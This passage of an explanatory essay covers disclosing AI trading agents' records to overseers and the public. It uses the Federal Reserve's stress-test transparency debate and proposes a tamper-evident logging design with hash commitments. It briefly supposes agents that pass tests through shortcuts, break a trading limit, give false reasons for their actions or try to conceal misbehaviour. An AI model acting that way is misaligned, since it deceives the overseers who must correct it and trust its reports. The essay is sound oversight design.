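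Partial disclosure can also harm the people it is supposed to help. Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, study customers who see a simplified explanation of a pricing model and change their behaviour to get a better price. Suppose an insurer's explanation suggests that a $200 tracking device will cut a driver's premium by $300, but the real cut is $100. The driver buys the device and is $100 worse off. Vo and colleagues prove that a simplified explanation can mislead people whenever it overstates the benefit of a change. They recommend suggesting a specific action and stating its exact result, such as "install this device and your premium will fall from $1,000 to $900". The driver can then see that the device isn't worth buying. The insurer reveals only one point of its model to each customer, although customers could piece together more of it by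 comparing the suggestions they received.

### The Federal Reserve publishes its stress-test models

The Federal Reserve has faced this choice with its own models. Every year it estimates how much large American banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. Since 2020 the results have helped set each bank's *stress capital buffer*, the capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) it must hold above the basic minimum. Suppose a bank's capital is 12% of its assets, weighted by risk, and falls to 9.5% at the worst point of the test. If the bank also plans to pay dividends worth 0.5% of those assets, its buffer is 3%. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, that is $30 billion, and reducing the projected fall by 0.1 percentage points would lower the requirement by $1 billion.

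Stress tests meet all of Talbert's conditions. Banks have much to gain from gaming them and employ people who could work out how, and a model's projection can differ from a bank's true losses in a crisis. For years the Fed described its models only broadly. In 2019 it began publishing some equations and showing how the models treated sample loan portfolios.

In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2020) compared secrecy with openness mathematically. In their model, a bank knows how well a risky asset would hold up in a crisis, but the regulator has only an imperfect estimate. The bank wants to take more risk than is good for society. If the risky asset fails the test, the bank must replace it with a safe one and bear a cost.

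The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. A bank gains $6 million from any risky loan that passes. The regulator's normal test passes 80% of strong loans and 30% of weak ones, and an easier version passes 95% and 60%.

| Test | Cost of failing | Expected gain, strong loan | Expected gain, weak loan | Loans the bank makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, normal | $10 million | $2.8 million | −$5.2 million | Strong ones only |
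| Secret, normal | $40 million | −$3.2 million | −$26.2 million | None |
| Secret, easier | $40 million | $3.7 million | −$12.4 million | Strong ones only |
| Public, normal | Either | $6 million if it will pass | $6 million if it will pass | 80% of strong ones, 30% of weak ones |

When the test is public, the bank checks each loan in advance and makes all the loans that will pass, even the weak ones. Secrecy prevents this, but if failure is very costly, it also deters the bank from making good loans. The regulator can solve that problem by making the test easier. Leitner and Williams prove that if the regulator can set the difficulty freely, complete secrecy is always better than complete openness.

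This result can reverse when banks differ widely and must all take the same test. A bank that would lose only $5 million by failing expects to gain $1.6 million from a weak loan under the easier test. The easier test therefore tempts this bank to make the weak loan, even though it reassures more cautious banks. Leitner and Williams find that complete openness is better than secrecy if the differences between banks are large enough.

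Partial disclosure is sometimes also better than complete secrecy. The regulator might reveal only whether its estimate is above or below some cutoff, so that a bank with a low result becomes more careful. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, the published version of the paper, Leitner and Williams (2023) say this can help when banks have a strong appetite for risk or when capital shortfalls are not very costly. It works only if the regulator can commit to following its announced disclosure rule.

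The Federal Reserve moved to near-complete openness with *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), which proposed to publish full documentation of the models every year and to invite comments on important changes and on each year's hypothetical recession. Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argued in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that secrecy had made it hard for banks to plan their capital and for the public to scrutinise the test, and that banks had no meaningful way to appeal. Bowman also regretted that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable".

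Michael Barr, another member of the Fed's board, opposed the plan in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025). He predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the models understated, use temporary hedges to look safer on the day of the test, and comment only on features that raised their capital requirements. If banks neglected their own risk models in favour of the Fed's, he added, they might all crowd into the same assets.

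Barr calculated that three of the revised models would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. That figure measures the effect of changing the models. Nobody estimated the effect of gaming, although according to Barr, the proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase.

The Fed published the models' documentation along with the proposal in which it asked for comments on whether to make that documentation public. Barr objected that the Fed could not take the details back if the comments showed that publishing them was a mistake. This is a general argument for restricting access at first, because an overseer can still release a withheld record later.

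The Federal Reserve (2026) finalised the changes on 30 September, after the board voted 6–1 in favour (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The rules were largely the same as the proposal (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news report). From 2028 the Fed will average each bank's last two results. It expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements. But averaging does little to discourage gaming, because a trick that lowers one year's result by 0.2 percentage points will lower the buffer by 0.1 points in each of two years.

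It is too early to tell whether Barr was right. Large banks all passed the 2026 test and then paid record sums to shareholders, but they had all passed before too. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, saw one early sign of trouble in the Fed's February decision to keep banks' capital buffers at their old levels instead of updating them from the 2026 test. Barr blamed the decision on the new public comment process.

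Cofone and Strandburg warn mainly about organisations that use the danger of gaming as an excuse for secrecy. Here the banks, which stood to gain from gaming, were asking for openness, and groups representing them had sued the Fed for it. An overseer should therefore be as sceptical of the reasons people give for wanting to see a log as of those an operator gives for hiding it.

According to Banking Dive, Barr also suggested that the Fed stop using the tests to set binding capital requirements and raise those requirements separately. Banks would then gain less by gaming the tests, and the Fed could keep changing the tests to look for new risks. The operator of an AI agent can sometimes reduce the incentive for gaming in a similar way, by limiting how much money depends on any one decision.

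### How long to delay publication

Delaying disclosure works if the delay outlasts the sensitive period but ends while someone can still remedy any mistakes. The time available depends on the remedy. A fund may have only hours to cancel a mistaken trade but years to claim compensation for it. It can correct a faulty decision rule at any time, but the losses grow while it waits.

Sometimes no delay is both long enough to stop rivals from exploiting an agent's records and short enough for outsiders to catch its mistakes in time. Suppose a faulty rule makes a fund's trading agent overpay by $40,000 every trading day, and rivals could exploit its records for 60 trading days. If the operator waits that long to publish, the fund loses $2.4 million before any outsider notices. An overseer who reads the records in confidence and stops the agent after three days limits the loss to $120,000. Delayed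 disclosure therefore lets the public judge the overseer afterwards, but someone with earlier access has to catch urgent mistakes.

If publication waits until the operator replaces a sensitive decision rule, the operator can postpone publication indefinitely by keeping the rule. The publication schedule therefore needs a deadline that applies even if some information is still sensitive.

### What totals leave out

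A total keeps individual actions confidential only if it combines enough of them, which the Federal Reserve's district totals for emergency loans often did not. But a total that combines many actions can also hide the one overseers need to see. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 trades, of which 999 earn $100 each and one loses $90,000 because the agent ignored its loss limit. The total is a profit of $9,900, and an overseer who saw only that figure would have no reason to suspect a problem. Adding the largest single loss to the summary would expose this mistake, but only if someone had thought to include it beforehand.

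People who test AI agents have the same difficulty with pass-or-fail scores. An agent may pass by finding a shortcut that would not work outside the test, or fail because the testers gave it faulty software. It may also complete a task correctly but do something dangerous along the way. Testers can distinguish these cases by reading the log of what the agent received, did and produced. Error rates and totals can help an overseer decide which logs to read first, but they do not show why an agent made a mistake.

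### Who can read the records in confidence

Confidential disclosure requires overseers who can understand the records. Cofone and Strandburg note that evaluating an automated system may take expertise in both data science and the field where the operator uses it. Overseers of a bond-trading agent, for example, may need to know how a language model can misread a price feed and be able to recognise an unusually expensive trade. Talbert wants independent auditors with the authority to inspect private models, and wants operators to be required to tell regulators when their systems perform much worse for some groups.

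Overseers also need independence from the operator. An auditor whom the operator chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so Cofone and Strandburg advise paying attention to who funds the work. They also suggest matching the overseer to the operator. For example, a government agency is better suited to checking a private company than to checking another part of the government.

Finally, an overseer who finds a fault must have the power to pause the agent or require a repair, and should not need the operator's permission to tell the public about an unrepaired fault.

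Anyone allowed to read the records could leak them or trade on them. If each of ten readers has an independent 1% chance of leaking a record during its sensitive period, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. With 50 readers, it is about 40%. Talbert points to the US Census Bureau's research centres, where approved researchers study confidential data in a secure setting without taking it away. A similar centre could let researchers study old AI logs, but it would be too slow for an overseer who must stop an agent the same day.

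### Combining the designs

The weaknesses of these designs are different enough that an operator can use them together. The following arrangement has five parts.

1. **A separate recorder.** Someone other than the agent keeps the log. For a trading agent this could be the broker, the firm that carries out its orders. The agent cannot change the record, which matters if AI systems try to conceal their misbehaviour.
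2. **A cryptographic commitment.** The recorder publishes a short code that fixes the contents of each record soon after the action.
3. **Immediate access for overseers.** They receive the full records within minutes.
4. **Periodic totals.** The public receives regular summaries, including error rates and the largest losses.
5. **Full release on a preset date.** The overseers, not the operator, decide on any extension and must publish a reason. There is also a final date that they cannot extend.

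A commitment, like those Anthropic publishes for undisclosed software flaws, uses a *hash function*, a formula that turns a file of any size into a code of fixed length. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different code. The widely used SHA-256 produces 64-character codes. It has about 10⁷⁷ possible codes, and nobody has published a practical way to find two files that share one.

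Nobody can work backwards from the code to the file, but people can guess. If an outsider knows everything about a record except how many shares the agent bought, and the number is below a million, a computer can quickly calculate the code for every possibility and see which one matches. The recorder therefore adds a long random number to each record and keeps it secret until release. It also includes the previous code:

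code = *H*(record, random number, previous code),

where *H* is the hash function. Each code now depends on all the earlier ones, so anyone who removes or changes an old record must also change every later code, and people who saved copies will notice.

The timing of the codes can also reveal information. If the recorder published a code after every trade, outsiders could count the trades and see when they happened. It should instead publish at fixed times, such as once an hour, even when the agent has done nothing.

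### An agent buying over five days

Suppose a fund's agent must buy one million shares between Monday and Friday. The price starts at $50, rises 10 cents for every 100,000 shares anyone buys, and falls 10 cents for every 100,000 anyone sells. If nobody responds, the price reaches $51 and the agent pays an average of $50.50 per share.

The agent buys 200,000 shares on Monday, which raises the price to $50.20. If the fund published its log that evening, including the plan for the week, other traders could buy 300,000 shares on Tuesday morning at an average of $50.35. The agent would then buy its remaining 800,000 shares at an average of $50.90 instead of $50.60, which would cost the fund an extra $240,000. On Friday evening the other traders could sell at an average of $51.15 and make $240,000. An employee of the overseer who secretly made the same trades could earn just as much, so the overseer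 should bar its staff from trading the shares and record who opens the log.

Under the combined design, the fund publishes only hourly codes about the purchase during the week. The release date also has to follow a standing rule, such as six weeks after the end of every trading week, because traders would infer from a special announcement that something unusual was going on.

The fund's plan limits the agent to 250,000 shares a day. The agent buys 200,000 on each of the first two days, but on Wednesday it mistakes a weekly trading volume for a daily one and buys 350,000.

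| When | What the overseers know | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | The plan and the daily limit | A code for the plan |
| During each day | Every order and the data behind it, within minutes | One code per hour |
| Wednesday evening | That the agent broke its limit, and why | Nothing new |
| End of the month | The same records | Total purchases for the month |
| Six weeks after Friday | The same records | Every record, with its random number |

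The overseers pause the agent on Wednesday evening, and the operator corrects how it reads the data. The agent then buys 125,000 shares on each of the last two days. The week's total is one million shares at an average of $50.50, as planned. A weekly summary would therefore have hidden the mistake. The mistake added no cost because, in this example, the price depends only on how much the agent buys in total. In a real market, buying faster often costs more.

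Even the monthly total could be sensitive if the fund planned to buy more shares the next month. In that case, the overseers could include it in a later summary.

Suppose the fund is buying the same share again when the six weeks end, and its operator asks for an extension. Publishing the full reason would tell traders that the fund was back in the market. The overseers could instead announce that they had extended the period by six weeks for a "market-sensitive" reason, then publish the full reason later with the records. If they allowed at most two extensions, the public would see everything within 18 weeks. An operator that still needed a secret decision rule would have to adopt a new one by then.

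### What a commitment cannot prove

If codes computed from the records on the release date match the codes the recorder published earlier, nobody has changed the records since then. This check protects the public from overseers as well as operators, because the two might otherwise agree to delete a mistake from the records.

The codes cannot show that the log is complete. If the agent bought shares through a second broker that kept no record, every code would still match. An overseer can look for missing trades by comparing the log with the fund's account. If the fund owns 1,040,000 more shares than it did on Monday and the log shows purchases of 1,000,000, then 40,000 shares are unexplained. This check fails if the agent also used an account the overseer does not know about.

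A record with a matching code can also still be false. If the price feed was wrong on Wednesday, the log preserves the wrong price, and the overseer needs a second copy of the price from the exchange to discover the error. A commitment doesn't make the agent's stated reasons more reliable either. An agent might write that it bought quickly because it expected the price to rise when it had actually misread the volume. The overseer can test that explanation by giving a copy of the agent the same data with the volume labelled correctly. If the copy no longer tries to buy 350,000 shares, the stated reason was probably false or incomplete.
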